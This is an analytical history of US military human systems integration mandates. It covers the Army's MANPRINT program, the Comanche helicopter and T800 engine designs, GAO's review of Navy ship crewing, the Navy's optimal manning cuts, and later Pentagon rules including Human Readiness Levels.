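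Booher later condensed his experience into ten principles in the 2003 *Handbook of Human Systems Integration*, which he edited. Three are largely about authority: leadership from the top, a commitment to designing around people, and an organisation that brings all the domains together. Two concern contracts. The buyer should make HSI count in source selection and write it into the procurement documents. Three are about measurement: numerical measures of human performance, tools for analysing it, and tests and assessments of the results. The last two concern skills: qualified practitioners and a program to educate people in HSI.

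MANPRINT's rules covered all four areas, but rules work better for some than for others. The Army could order a command to make human factors a scoring criterion, then check the next request for proposals to see whether it had. It also ordered the Army Materiel Command to assign qualified specialists to its programs, but the order did not ensure that enough specialists were available. Automation Research Systems acknowledged that a bid-scoring panel would sometimes lack an expert in one of the domains, and told the other members to be ready to evaluate subjects outside their own fields.

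Booher, who spent nine years running a program built on a regulation, came to think that regulations and specifications were "necessary, but not sufficient" for a lasting influence on engineers. He thought engineers also needed advice from someone they trusted who understood the problems of the particular system they were building.

### Which duties were binding

In 1987, the main MANPRINT regulation, AR 602-2, already assigned duties to Army headquarters and the major commands. The Army reissued it in 1994, 2001, 2014, 2015 and 2022. Its stated purpose changed little for two decades. The 1994 version set out policy, responsibilities and "documentation requirements", and stressed front-end planning. The 2015 version, *Human Systems Integration in the System Acquisition Process*, kept that language under the new name. The 2022 purpose statement refers to assigning requirements for HSI and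 doesn't single out documentation.

Such statements do not show which duties a program could skip. The companion regulation, guides and handbooks are more informative, and their wording varies a good deal.

| Duty | 1986 to 1991 | Around 2000 | 2003 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management plan | Required at the start for every system, but the working group could stop maintaining it | "Highly desirable" | Defense Department instruction: the manager "shall" have an HSI plan |
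| Human factors assessment | Had to begin six months before each major milestone, with no waivers | Laboratory prepared it near the end of each phase | Part of the combined assessment |
| Combined MANPRINT assessment | Sample plan included a briefing to the review council | "When needed/requested", if resources allowed | Three planned over a program's life |

The management plan changed the most. In 1986 it was central to MANPRINT. *MANPRINT Management*, another chapter of the Army's handbook, explains that by the late 1990s the Army no longer required one. A Defense Department regulation still required an HSI "strategy" early in each program, and separate Pentagon guidance recommended, but did not require, a written plan for systems with complicated controls, high staffing or training costs, or safety concerns. In May 2003, according to Drillings, a new Defense Department instruction again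 required managers to have a comprehensive plan.

Detailed instructions for carrying out a mandatory regulation could be optional. The U.S. Army's *Army Acquisition Procedures* (2018), which replaced MANPRINT with HSI throughout, is a pamphlet of "discretionary guidance".

Under the 1986 rule, a working group could already skip the plan for something as simple as a pistol cartridge, as long as it wrote down a reason. Once the plan became optional, a program could skip the explanation too. This saved some paperwork, but the managers least interested in soldiers' problems were the most likely to skip both.

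The wording of a binding duty also affected how easily others could check compliance. The 1991 regulation ordered the Army to give human factors "equal priority" with other engineering work, and a manager could claim to have done so regardless of what had happened. The same regulation required an assessment to begin six months before a major milestone, which anyone could check by comparing the dates.

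## How human factors shaped the T800 engine and the Comanche helicopter

In the early 1980s the Army began planning a light helicopter to replace several ageing types, including the OH-58 Kiowa scout and the AH-1 Cobra gunship. It called the project LHX (Light Helicopter Experimental) and later named the aircraft the RAH-66 Comanche. MANPRINT's staff could therefore work on a major weapon before anyone had designed it. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before it entered service. But the design history of the helicopter and its T800 engine shows what companies did when they knew the Army would judge their bids partly on human factors.

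Most of this history comes from people who took part in it. *Human Factors Integration* (Booher, 1997) gives the fullest account, and Booher directed MANPRINT for most of the period. The Comanche chapter relies on a 1995 report that drew on five years of records from the contractor and the program office. The report's lead author, James Minninger, had been the helicopter program's assistant manager for MANPRINT, according to an Army profile, *Army manpower estimate expert brings Human Systems Integration, veteran knowledge*. These people knew the design well, but they were also judging their own work. *A Case History of the United States Army RAH-66 Comanche Helicopter* (Galindo, 2000) offers a partial check, because Galindo was an Army captain writing a thesis outside the program, though with the help of interviews with its staff.

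### The T800 engine

The Army bought the engine separately from the rest of the helicopter. In its request for proposals, the Army required that the new engine not increase the number of people needed to maintain it or the skills they must have. The winner was the Light Helicopter Turbine Engine Company, which the engine makers Allison and Garrett had formed in 1984.

The Army had wanted something similar from the Black Hawk, but never specified what skills it expected the mechanics to have. For the T800, it put the limit in the request for proposals. Engineers had to find their own ways to make maintenance easier, because the limit did not dictate a design.

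Booher lists many of the results. The engine had a single electrical harness with 19 connectors, each with a different pin arrangement, so a mechanic could not plug a cable into the wrong socket. The designers routed the 11 fuel and oil lines so that nobody could use them as handholds. They put the oil-level indicator where a mechanic could see it without removing anything, and they made it unnecessary to adjust the engine in the field after a repair. No job required a torque wrench, which tightens a bolt to a set force. The Army therefore needed fewer tools and could do some of the work at a simpler level of maintenance. The engine also came apart into modules, which removed the need for scheduled overhauls. The designers used the same reasoning for the connectors as Chapanis did for his shaped levers, but they applied it before the engine was in service.

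Mechanics in the field needed only six common hand tools, according to *The MANPRINT Program*, a promotional web page from the U.S. Army. The page credits this with cutting the tools that depots had to stock by 76%, but it doesn't explain how simpler work in the field would have reduced the tools at depots, which do the heavier repairs.

MANPRINT's contribution is hard to separate from that of the reliability and logistics specialists, who wanted many of the same features. Booher claims only that MANPRINT's visibility made those specialists' programs more effective. But the staffing limit probably explains why the engineers paid so much attention to tools and skills, since even a very reliable engine can need a specialist with a calibrated wrench when it breaks.

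### How the Army scored the Comanche bids

Boeing and Sikorsky competed as a team against McDonnell Douglas and Bell for the helicopter itself. In November 1988 the Army gave each team a contract worth about $167 million to refine its design. In April 1991, as Galindo records, the Army chose Boeing-Sikorsky to build prototypes.

Earlier competitions had buried the MANPRINT domains inside other categories. This time the Army made "MANPRINT and training" a category of its own, with 17.5% of the total score. Reliability and logistics had another 17.5%, and one review team handled both, so together they matched the 35% for technical merit. The Army announced this in the request for proposals. (Production planning had a further 10%. The weights that Booher gives add up to 80%.)

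Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that one bidder leads by 20 points on MANPRINT and training. That lead adds 20 × 0.175 = 3.5 points to its overall score, so its rival needs a technical lead of 3.5 ÷ 0.35 = 10 points to cancel it. A company could therefore be noticeably worse on technical merit and still win if its helicopter was much easier to operate and maintain and the bids were otherwise equal.

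Without a separate category, human factors could have counted for very little in the competition. Crew stations, the part of a helicopter where human factors specialists can contribute most, made up 6% of the air-vehicle score. The air vehicle was 40% of the technical score, which was 35% of the total. Crew stations therefore accounted for about 0.8% of the total score (0.06 × 0.40 × 0.35).

| Where one bidder leads by 20 points | Weight in the total | Gain in the total score | Technical lead that cancels it |
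|---|---|---|---|
| Crew stations only | 0.84% | 0.17 | About 0.5 points, elsewhere in the technical score |
| MANPRINT and training | 17.5% | 3.5 | 10 points |
| MANPRINT and training, plus reliability and logistics | 35% | 7 | 20 points |

This arithmetic assumes that the board simply added weighted numbers. The influence of human factors was probably larger than 17.5%, because many technical categories also depended on them. Booher considered this overlap even more important to the design than the separate category, once industry believed that the Army was serious. In its handbook for bid evaluators, Automation Research Systems had treated overlap as a hazard and told MANPRINT evaluators to divide topics with the other panels so that nobody accidentally counted the same merit twice. A buyer would need to follow that advice to know how much weight a discipline has, but the Comanche's designers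 may have paid more attention to human factors because the Army did not follow it.

Booher writes that a company could win or lose the contract on MANPRINT, but does not report the two teams' scores. Without them, we can't tell whether MANPRINT decided the award. The weights could still have affected both designs, since neither team knew beforehand how close the result would be.

The Army also required the bidders to commit by contract to their MANPRINT goals. This mattered because a promise in a bid is not necessarily enforceable. Automation Research Systems warned evaluators that "shall" obligates a contractor, while "will" or "should" only states an intention.

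Boeing-Sikorsky no longer had a rival after it won, but the contract gave it other reasons to keep working on ease of maintenance. Galindo describes a clause that let the company trade one property of the helicopter against another without waiting for a contract change. The company risked losing part of its fee if the aircraft fell outside agreed ranges for weight, flight performance, radar detectability, crashworthiness and resistance to gunfire. It could earn a larger fee by improving the balance between cost, performance and ease of support, and it might have to pay for reliability problems out of its production profits. Contractors in the 1970s had no comparable reason to spend money on making mechanics' work easier.

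### One pilot or two

The most important human factors decision, whether the new helicopter would have a crew of one or two, came years before the scoring. The Army hoped that one person could fly it and fight with it, although none of the Army's existing scout or attack aircraft had a crew of one. A second seat would add an estimated 600 to 750 pounds. The Army set up a study group at its aviation center to examine crew size and other choices. *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* (Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk, 1985) reports the group's work on crews and cockpits.

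Analysts picked 29 segments from 24 typical missions and scored the crew's tasks for a computer model similar to the later IMPRINT. The model registered an overload when the combined score for any one kind of load, such as visual, reached 8 within a half-second interval. The analysts ran the model for one and two crew members, with and without automation of jobs such as navigation and target recognition. Booher reports the number of overloads, and Hickman and colleagues report how many mission segments contained them.

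| Crew | Automation | Overloads | Segments with an overload, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot | None | 263 | 29 |
| Two pilots | None | 43 | 15 |
| One pilot | Full | 10 | 2 |
| Two pilots | Full | 0 | 0 |

Automation alone removed 253 of the 263 overloads, and a second pilot alone removed 220. The ten overloads that remained with automation were in two segments, reconnaissance and attacking ground targets, which were the main reasons for buying the helicopter. A manager who saw only the totals might have concluded that ten overloads were tolerable, or that a little more automation would remove them. The "full automation" in the model also exceeded the Army's draft requirements. With the equipment in that draft, the analysts expected overloads to remain in several critical segments and possibly to increase.

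The numbers were less solid than they look. *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design*, by Aldrich and Szabo of the company that developed the model, reports that the Army had already used the model's predictions to help choose between one and two pilots, although nobody had validated them. The task ratings, the practice of adding them together and the threshold of 8 all still needed testing. A different threshold would have produced different counts of overloads. The finding that two people had fewer overloads than one would have been hard to overturn, but it was also the easiest to reach without a computer.

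The group also had evidence from a simulator at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, where four pilots flew a single-seat version. Other enemy weapons repeatedly destroyed the helicopter while the pilot was guiding a missile to a tank. The simulator's voice controls sometimes failed to fire a weapon on command, which immediately put the pilots under more stress. Separate modelling suggested that a two-seat helicopter would be about 25% more survivable, because the second person could take over. In Navy records, the two-seat A-6 attack aircraft had a lifetime mishap rate of 1.52, compared with 2.66 for the single-seat A-7. Hickman and colleagues acknowledged that such figures did not translate directly to helicopters.

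They also saw that one possible mistake would be harder to correct than the other. If the Army chose one seat and it failed, the program would have to stop while engineers redesigned the aircraft. If it chose two and one pilot turned out to be enough, it could use the extra seat's space for fuel or equipment. The group therefore recommended two seats until better technology and simulations had shown that one pilot could cope. This is a practical case of the lock-in argument, and it holds whether the right threshold is 7, 8 or 9.

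The Army chose a two-seat helicopter that one pilot could fly if necessary. Booher attributes the decision to the workload analysis. Galindo attributes it to cockpit technology studies by five companies, which found that some situations needed one person to operate the aircraft and another to coordinate. These explanations probably describe parts of the same process, since both concern workload and the 1985 study group planned to revise its conclusions as the company studies progressed.

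The second seat added to the manpower demands that MANPRINT was supposed to limit. The Army would need more flight crew, and the extra cockpit equipment would require about 12% more maintenance support than a single-seat version. The Army accepted this, and still forecast that a light infantry division would need about a quarter fewer people, mostly in maintenance, than it had with the old helicopters. A specialist responsible only for manpower would have had good reason to argue for one seat. The Army had joined the MANPRINT domains together so that it could weigh trade-offs like this one, between extra mechanics and the pilot's workload.

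### The rotor blade, the cockpit and the airframe

Boeing-Sikorsky's original rotor blade met the government's specification, but the team's own MANPRINT and logistics staff thought it would be hard to maintain and transport. The team was still competing with McDonnell Douglas and did not want to spend design effort on something the Army had not required. The staff persisted, and the team agreed to develop a modular blade that was easier to maintain, harder to install wrongly and less dependent on tight fits. The extra analysis, testing and drawing took 395 hours, which Booher thought had probably cost the company less than $50,000. A later estimate put the savings over the fleet's life at about $150 million.

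Competition can also discourage good human factors work. In this case, the rivalry made the team less willing to improve a blade that already satisfied the customer. The issue stayed under discussion because the team employed people whose job was to raise it, and the Army's rules and scoring had given companies a reason to employ them. Booher does not explain what changed the designers' minds, but the early timing helped. By contrast, Boeing's designers resisted complaints about the 767's stiff radio knobs and relented only after the company had ordered the equipment.

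The human factors group analysed the crew's cockpit tasks and tried to reduce the number of steps that had to be done in sequence. The best-known result is a shorter procedure for reporting a target. Booher gives the example of a crew that has spotted the advance guard of an enemy battalion. On the OH-58D, the most modern scout helicopter then in service, the crew needed 34 steps to report it, working through menus and typing codes on a keyboard. On the Comanche, the crew needed five: open a window on the tactical display, move a cursor to the target, select it, choose a type of report and send it.

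The comparison somewhat overstates the Comanche's improvement. The 34 steps are a sequence of 17 that the crew does twice, because the example includes two types of vehicle. With one type, the number of steps would have fallen from 17 to five. That would still have been a large improvement for someone flying below the treetops, but much of it depended on new displays and computers as well as on the task analysis.

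The designers also changed the helicopter's structure so that mechanics could reach the equipment inside while working in a field. They created a new load-bearing box of composite material. Because the box carried the loads, more than half of the outer skin could be doors and panels. Some panels opened into platforms for mechanics to stand on, so they didn't need to bring ladders. Two people could load the missiles in under 13 minutes.

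Engineers liked a design for the Comanche that put the tail rotor inside the tail fin because it flew efficiently, and a safety analysis during the comparison of designs rated it eight times safer than a conventional tail rotor. The team then added a shroud to protect people on the ground. The shroud added unplanned weight, and weight was a scored item. According to Booher, specialists in safety, maintenance and flight operations argued for the shroud together, and the team saved weight elsewhere to compensate. MANPRINT deserves some of the credit for the shroud, but the Comanche would probably have had an enclosed tail rotor even without MANPRINT.

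### Soldiers at the contractor's plant

Before the Army chose a winner, it sent experienced pilots and mechanics to advise the companies during design. After the award, it placed a permanent team of soldiers with Boeing-Sikorsky. They represented the Training and Doctrine Command, which spoke for the helicopter's future users, and were not part of the program manager's office or the Pentagon office that oversaw the plant. Under a typical contract, users would not have been this involved until full-scale development, about three and a half years later.

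In *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology* (Garamone, 1998), Chief Warrant Officer Pat King, a member of the Army team, explained the value of a mechanic with 16 years' experience. Such a mechanic had replaced electronic units on aircraft outdoors "while holding a flashlight in his mouth". Designers could not have learned this from Army records of aptitude scores and body sizes.

The soldiers also sped up approvals. Booher reports that one change to the rotor design took 30 days to pass between the contractor and the government for approval, instead of the usual 12 months. This is a single example, presumably a favourable one, and it doesn't show that the resulting design was better. Still, a long approval process discourages small improvements, because a designer who expects to wait a year may decide that a more convenient bolt isn't worth the trouble.

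Program managers used their own funds to make sure the users' representatives attended important meetings. Galindo thought this also gave the aviation community a sense of ownership that lasted through repeated budget cuts and kept the requirements relatively stable. Stable requirements would have helped the human factors work too, since changing a requirement can make an earlier analysis useless.

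### How much the mandate caused

Boeing-Sikorsky attributed 500 design improvements to MANPRINT. The figure is of limited use because the company was reporting to a customer that had made MANPRINT a large part of the competition, and good engineers would have made some of the same improvements anyway. The individual cases are more informative, and they suggest different causes.

The mandate's influence is clearest in the T800's staffing limit and in the separate MANPRINT score. Both placed demands on companies while the Army could still refuse them the contract. The decision on two seats is weaker evidence of the mandate's influence because, although the MANPRINT campaign had begun in 1984, the 1985 study came out before the written regulation and almost six years before the Army picked a winner. The study shows what human factors analysis could do at the concept stage when a program paid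 for it early enough.

MANPRINT took about 4% of the Comanche's design budget, and Booher thought an ordinary program would have spent nearly as much on the same domains separately. By his account, the mandate worked mainly because specialists worked as a group, started early, and had advice that designers had to consider, rather than because it increased spending.

Senior backing helped them get that attention. In 1984 the Army appointed Brigadier General Ronald Andreson, who had managed the Black Hawk program, to run the LHX. His charter gave him the full line authority of the general in charge of the Army Materiel Command. Andreson said, in an account Galindo cites, that he had not had such independence on the Black Hawk. A manager in that position could accept a human factors recommendation without persuading several headquarters. Few programs could expect the same treatment. Todd Weiler,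 a senior Army civilian in charge of manpower, told Garamone that MANPRINT was "too important to be dependent on personalities".

The helicopter also had unusual help from researchers. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Early MPT Estimation Methods* (1990) explains that the institute used the LHX as a test case for new ways of estimating manpower, personnel and training needs. Its teams developed their models on the helicopter's data and briefed the program office on the results between 1985 and 1988. One of these models produced the forecast that a division would need a quarter fewer people. An ordinary program would have had to use existing methods or wait for new ones.

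Finally, the Comanche was a new design. McDonnell Douglas had a MANPRINT team on the Longbow version of the Apache, an attack helicopter already in service, and Booher describes several of its corrections. To reach a pin under the pilot's right-hand console, a mechanic would have had to remove a fan and an evaporator, which required a second mechanic from another specialty. The designers moved both parts slightly towards the tail. New brackets would also have stopped the crew's seats from collapsing properly in a crash, so the designers altered them for less than $10,000. The seat correction may have mattered more to a pilot than anything in the Comanche's cockpit. But the Apache's specialists had to work around an existing frame, and could not realistically have asked for a new load-bearing structure so that mechanics could open half the skin.

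## Why requirements were often not carried out

The Comanche program had a general with unusual authority and a scoring system that rewarded human factors work, but most programs had only the written rules. The best evidence of what those rules achieved by themselves is GAO's 2003 review, which compared four ships the Navy was developing at about the same time. Under Pentagon policy, program managers were supposed to develop an HSI approach early, but only one of the four programs did so thoroughly.

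### Four ships under one policy

The DD(X) was a destroyer. The T-AKE was a cargo ship for resupplying warships at sea, the JCC(X) was a floating headquarters, and the LHA(R) was an assault ship that would carry Marines.

| Ship | HSI work at the concept stage | Formal crew target | Expected crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD(X) | Extensive | 95 to 150, later 125 to 175 | At most 175, against 365 on the older destroyer |
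| T-AKE | Partial | None | 172, against 182 to 215 on similar ships |
| JCC(X) | Very limited | None | Pentagon cancelled the ship first |
| LHA(R) | Very little | None | No more than the older ship's 1,230 or so |

The DD(X)'s managers had a staffing target from the beginning. In 1993 the document that justified the ship called for enough automation to cut manpower significantly. In 1997 the Navy made crew size a key performance parameter, a requirement so central that missing it can put the whole program in question. The Navy hoped for a crew of 95 and would accept up to 150. A year later, the Pentagon's acquisition chief demanded proof, before construction began, that the ship would meet the limit.

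Designers therefore had to find work they could remove. They planned compartments without corners to reduce cleaning, deck coverings that needed no maintenance, and computer-based navigation. Program officials told GAO that an informal goal, or one set later, would have been much less effective.

The T-AKE program applied HSI to almost everything except the ship's main job, passing cargo to other ships at sea, even though that job was one of the biggest influences on crew size. The T-AKE had to connect with every other ship in the fleet, so its requirements specified the Navy's standard transfer equipment, and its managers concluded that redesigning a procedure the whole Navy shared was outside their role. They worked on moving cargo inside the ship instead, and cut 12 posts from the Navy's first estimate of the civilian crew. Using civilian mariners instead of Navy sailors made a much bigger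 difference to crew size. The older cargo ships had needed 435 or 508 people when Navy sailors crewed them.

The JCC(X)'s founding document asked for automation "wherever practical" but also said that the Navy expected no change in manpower. The ship would carry a command staff as well as its own crew, and a larger staff needed a larger crew. Navy analysts considered staffs of 500 to 1,500, compared with staffs of 285 to 449 on existing command ships, but nobody used HSI to work out how large the staff should be. The program planned to start its HSI work in the next phase, but the Pentagon cancelled the ship before then, partly because the estimated crew was too large.

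The LHA(R) is the most discouraging case for supporters of mandates, because its founding document explicitly required HSI. But the same document said the Navy expected no change in personnel. Program officials thought the concept phase was too early to begin HSI, and aimed only to keep the crew no larger than on the old ships. GAO calculated that a crew 25% smaller would save nearly $1 billion over each ship's life.

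Four ships are a small sample, and none was in service, so GAO was mostly comparing intentions. A destroyer may also be easier to automate than an assault ship with 1,700 Marines aboard. But the LHA(R)'s managers had not compared the crews that different designs would need, so they could not know how much smaller the crew could be.

### GAO's four explanations

GAO first blamed managers' discretion. The Pentagon's compulsory policy and its optional guidebook both called for an HSI strategy "early" in a program, but neither defined "early" or required managers to compare the crews of rival concepts before choosing a concept. Navy guides recommended an HSI assessment at every milestone, but managers were free to ignore them.

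Money was the second problem. The LHA(R) program received $20 million for research and development from its start in 2001 through fiscal year 2002. Its officials considered this too little to develop new technology. They hoped to borrow labour-saving equipment from the DD(X) and a new aircraft carrier but had not identified any, and the DD(X)'s own officials doubted that other ships could adopt its technology cheaply. The Navy also paid sailors from central accounts, so officers in the fleet tended to see them as a "free resource".

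The Navy was supposed to have dealt with funding long before, in a 1985 instruction that required managers of ship programs to identify human factors requirements and make sure that they had enough resources to meet them (Huber, Bost and Koscinski, 2004, *The Role of the Sailor as a Networked Element of Sea Power*). Such a requirement does not help a manager much if someone else sets the budget.

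GAO's third explanation was that the offices overseeing HSI could review documents and give advice but could not force a program to act on it. In October 2002 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys the Navy's ships, created an HSI directorate to certify that new ships had the right crews. The directorate's founding documents did not say how it would certify a ship, at what stage, or what would happen to a program that failed.

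Huber and his co-authors, who belonged to this directorate, reported that by March 2004 it had assessed 15% of the command's programs and was planning its first certifications, for the DD(X) and a smaller warship, at their preliminary design reviews. That was progress, but the Navy has already chosen a ship's concept by preliminary design. The LHA(R)'s managers wanted to begin their HSI work at about this stage, which GAO considered too late.

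The last explanation was the Navy's culture and its many personnel rules. Navy practice put about 11 people on the bridge, while a commercial ship had one on watch and another on standby. The DD(X) program took about 18 months to get agreement to cut the flight operations crew from 48 to 15, and it had many more rules to change. Some of the resistance was reasonable, because a warship may need extra people to fight fires and flooding after an attack, and the automation that the DD(X) would use for damage control was still immature. Captains would also bear the risk of a smaller crew without seeing any of the savings.

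Discretion seems the most important of the four reasons, because the DD(X) program faced the same culture and weak oversight offices as the other programs, but its managers had to defend a crew-size target at every review. GAO recommended that the Navy require HSI assessments while it was still comparing concepts, and make the resulting crew size a key performance parameter for each new system. The Pentagon agreed, and the Navy promised a mandatory program called SEAPRINT, modelled on MANPRINT.

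But when the Navy restructured the DD(X) program in November 2001, it raised the acceptable crew from 150 to 175. GAO had estimated that a crew of 150 would save about $600 million per ship over 35 years, which works out at roughly $80,000 per sailor per year. At that rate, a crew of 175 would save about $530 million.

The DD(X) became the Zumwalt class. The Navy had once planned 32 ships but built three, and the first joined the fleet in 2016, about five years later than the Navy had expected in 2003. GAO's estimate of $18 billion in savings was for 32 ships. Even if all three ships kept to crews of 175, the savings would total about $1.6 billion.

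### "Optimal manning"

A small crew is a useful target if it makes designers reduce the work needed to run a ship. But a navy can also meet the target by cutting sailors without reducing the work, as the US Navy partly did on its existing ships in the 2000s.

The Navy's optimal manning initiative started in October 2001 with trials on one cruiser and one destroyer. In 2004, the Navy made changes across both ship types. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) reports that by 2009 the Navy had cut the number of enlisted sailors it said these ships needed by about 20%, and their actual crews by about 16%.

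Some of this was ordinary manpower analysis. The Navy studied the jobs on board, stopped posting lookouts on each side of the ship in normal conditions, and combined several watch positions into one. These changes did reduce the number of tasks sailors had.

The Navy also changed the formula it used to calculate crew sizes. Its analysts estimated how many hours of work a ship generated each week at sea, and a computer model converted this into a crew size using the number of hours each sailor had available. In February 2002 the Navy raised that number from 67 to 70. It also reduced the allowances for fatigue, interruptions and fetching tools.

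Suppose a ship generates 14,070 hours of work a week (an invented figure). It needs 210 sailors if each works 67 hours, but only 201 if each works 70. The longer week cuts nine posts without removing any tasks or adding any machines. If it applied to all of a ship's work, it would account for about a fifth of the 20% reduction. GAO found that the Navy had not done the analysis that its own guidance required before changing these standards.

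The Navy also counted only the work sailors did at sea. It had long assumed they had less to do in port, but had never tested this. Sailors told GAO that their work in port was growing. The Navy had tightened the rules for guarding ships, and its repair facilities ashore could do less to help with maintenance.

In 2003 the Navy also replaced a six-month course for junior officers with computer-based lessons, saving about $50 million a year. Leaders on 11 ships told GAO that people trained by the new methods needed more teaching on board, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. Someone looking only at the training budget or only at the crew list could have missed this problem, which is the kind HSI is supposed to catch before it affects sailors.

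By 2010 the Navy had concluded that cuts to its crews were harming its ships' readiness, and it began to reverse them. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), which treats 2003 to 2012 as the period of optimal manning, found that personnel spending had fallen for most types of ship, but higher maintenance costs had offset the savings. Maintenance backlogs had also grown.

GAO did not determine how much of this the smaller crews had caused. Navy officials also blamed longer deployments, and costs for most types of ship kept rising after the initiative ended. The cuts may have been only a minor cause, or neglected maintenance may take years to raise costs. The finding undermines the claim that the cuts saved money overall, but it does not show that they lost money.

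The Navy's own recalculation gave better evidence that the crews were too small. In 2018 it finished a study of how sailors spent their time, and the following year it revised its standard workweek and made work in port a main factor in setting crew sizes. Using these and other updated figures, the Navy calculated that the Arleigh Burke destroyer needed 32 more people (about 10%) and one type of amphibious ship needed 23 more (about 6%). GAO also found that crews on new classes of ship had grown as the Navy gained experience operating them.

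Optimal manning was largely a misuse of HSI. Huber and colleagues defined an optimised crew as the smallest one consistent with risk, cost, human performance and workload. To meet that definition, the Navy would have had to measure work in port. HSI reduces the work at the design stage and then sets the crew size, whereas planners who lengthen the official work week assume that the same sailors can do more. The job studies and combined watches were closer to real HSI and might have been harmless by themselves.

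HSI's supporters still bear some responsibility. Huber and colleagues themselves listed "optimal manning" among the benefits a program manager could expect from HSI, and in 2003 GAO had judged the four ships largely by how ambitious their planned crew cuts were. The Comanche's analysts, by contrast, had recommended a larger crew than the Army hoped for, and an office that can only recommend fewer people is not doing HSI.

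### Leaving human factors out of the contract

A program office can accept the case for human factors work and still not get it if the request for proposals doesn't require it. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies can each build a piece of military software for $40 million, and one wants to spend another $2 million interviewing users and testing early versions with them. If the request requires this work, both companies have to include it in their prices. Otherwise, the more careful company's bid is 5% higher and the evaluators have no criterion for giving it credit, so it will probably drop the work before bidding.

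The buyer can ask for the testing later, but that means changing the contract when the company no longer has a competitor to keep the cost down. Price and colleagues described the same omission in 1983. It is probably more likely with software than with ships. Ratanaphruks's 2026 study of ten defence programs describes human factors work on software as largely user interviews, product design and usability tests. A bidder can cut those activities without changing the product's specification.

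Two Navy ships show the difference a contract makes. The DD(X)'s design contract required the company to carry out and demonstrate an HSI effort, and limited the crew to 175. For the JCC(X), the Navy paid for a few small crewing studies. One contractor complained in its study that its HSI team had "very limited funds", no contact with the ship's likely users and no place in a wider engineering effort. The company was willing to do more, but the Navy had not ordered it.

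Buyers now have suitable wording. SAE International's *Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out what a contractor should do from design to disposal, as a list of "shall" statements that a program office can put in a contract. The statements are numbered to make it easier to adapt the list to the program, which is called "tailoring". Tailoring is sensible, since a radio does not need the same analysis as a submarine. But it also makes it easy for an office that is short of money to strike out the expensive items, and bidders will then leave them out too.

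### Issuing the mandate again

The Pentagon and Congress responded to these failures mostly by issuing more requirements.

| Year | Rule | Duty | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Main acquisition instruction | Managers must have a comprehensive HSI plan early in a program | How early |
| 2008 | Section 231 of the annual defence act | The Secretary of Defense must coordinate HSI and name a senior official to run it | What any particular program must do |
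| 2020 | Engineering instruction | A program's engineers must identify and manage HSI risks throughout its life | Whether officials will waive parts of the engineering plan |
| 2024 | Annual defence act for 2025 | The Pentagon must review a standard for "Human Readiness Levels" and report the levels of major programs | What happens to a program with a low level |

The 2008 statute has the most legal weight of these but places no duty on program managers. It is section 231 of Congress' *Public Law 110–181* (2008), the defence act for fiscal year 2008. The section gave the Secretary, acting through the under secretary for acquisition, 60 days to designate the senior official who would coordinate HSI across the Pentagon's programs and recommend what resources it needed. It provided no money for HSI and gave the official no power to stop a program.

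By fiscal year 2011 the Pentagon was carrying out the statute through a steering committee co-chaired by two directors, according to the *FY11 DoD HSI Management Plan*. A Pentagon directive has since moved responsibility further from the wording of the law. It puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of HSI policy, although the statute names the under secretary for acquisition.

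Even the statute's date has become confused. In 2023, DeLuca, the Pentagon official responsible for specialist engineering, quoted it in slides as section 902 of a 2019 law. That section seems only to have updated the under secretary's title after a reorganisation, as it did in another provision, according to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Anyone relying on the slides would think Congress had imposed a new duty rather than edited one that was already 11 years old.

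The 2020 engineering instruction made the engineers working for each program manager responsible for HSI risks throughout the program's life. But the summary in the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) also shows that the official who approves a program's engineering plan can waive parts of it, including the part on specialist engineering, which is where the Pentagon places HSI.

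In April 2022 the Pentagon issued a separate instruction for HSI, number 5000.95. Until then, HSI had been covered in an enclosure to the main acquisition instruction. A separate document is easier to find and easier for HSI specialists to cite when they disagree with a program manager, but it does not change the manager's budget or deadlines.

A new rule is sometimes a sign that the last one failed. The Navy proposed SEAPRINT in direct response to GAO's criticism, and DeLuca's slides list a request from the House Armed Services Committee, in its report on the 2017 defence bill, for stronger HSI language. But some new HSI rules are the same duties in a reorganised set of documents. The Pentagon rewrites its rules often. The DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, records four changes to a single acquisition instruction between April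 2020 and January 2021.

### Human Readiness Levels

The newest requirement is different because it involves a measurement, called Human Readiness Levels. Engineers have long used Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s, to describe how far a technology has progressed from basic research to a finished product. Human Readiness Levels apply the same idea to whether people can use the technology safely and effectively. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the main American professional body in the field, published the scale as a standard in 2021.

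The two levels are supposed to rise together. Suppose a program has a working prototype of a drone control station at technology level 7, but is only at human level 3 because it has barely studied the operators. A reviewer who knows nothing about human factors can see from the gap that the program has skipped something, whereas earlier mandates gave reviewers no such number.

Congress's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), the defence act for fiscal year 2025, became law on 23 December 2024. According to HFES's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025), the act requires the Pentagon to review the standard, decide whether it can use the standard in its procedures, and report the human readiness of all major programs.

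The Pentagon adopted the standard for human readiness levels on 1 August 2025. DeLuca said that the Pentagon had previously been unable to quantify a program's progress in HSI. But *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) says only that the scale "can be applied" within existing processes. Program offices can therefore use the scale, but adoption does not require them to reach a given level before a milestone.

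Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, was more optimistic at a conference in 2026. Aerospace America quotes her as saying that the Pentagon now treats human and technical readiness as "equal", but this is no easier to check than the "equal priority" the Army ordered in 1991. She also expects contractors to use the scale because it will appear in their contracts. If she is right, program offices will determine its influence each time they write a request for proposals.

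HFES has an interest in the law's success, since it wrote the standard and, by its own account, worked for several years with the firm Lewis-Burke Associates to get the provision into law. Its *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* also recommends that only certified practitioners oversee HSI work. The scale isn't bad because of this, and few other groups would have put in the work. But the society's interest is a reason to wait for results from programs before accepting its description of the law as a "major win".

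The scale could also fail as the Navy's crew targets did. A program office that rates its own system will be tempted to rate it generously, especially if Congress reads the results. An outside assessor would help. Publishing the tests behind each rating would also help, because a reviewer could then check whether real operators had used the system under realistic conditions.

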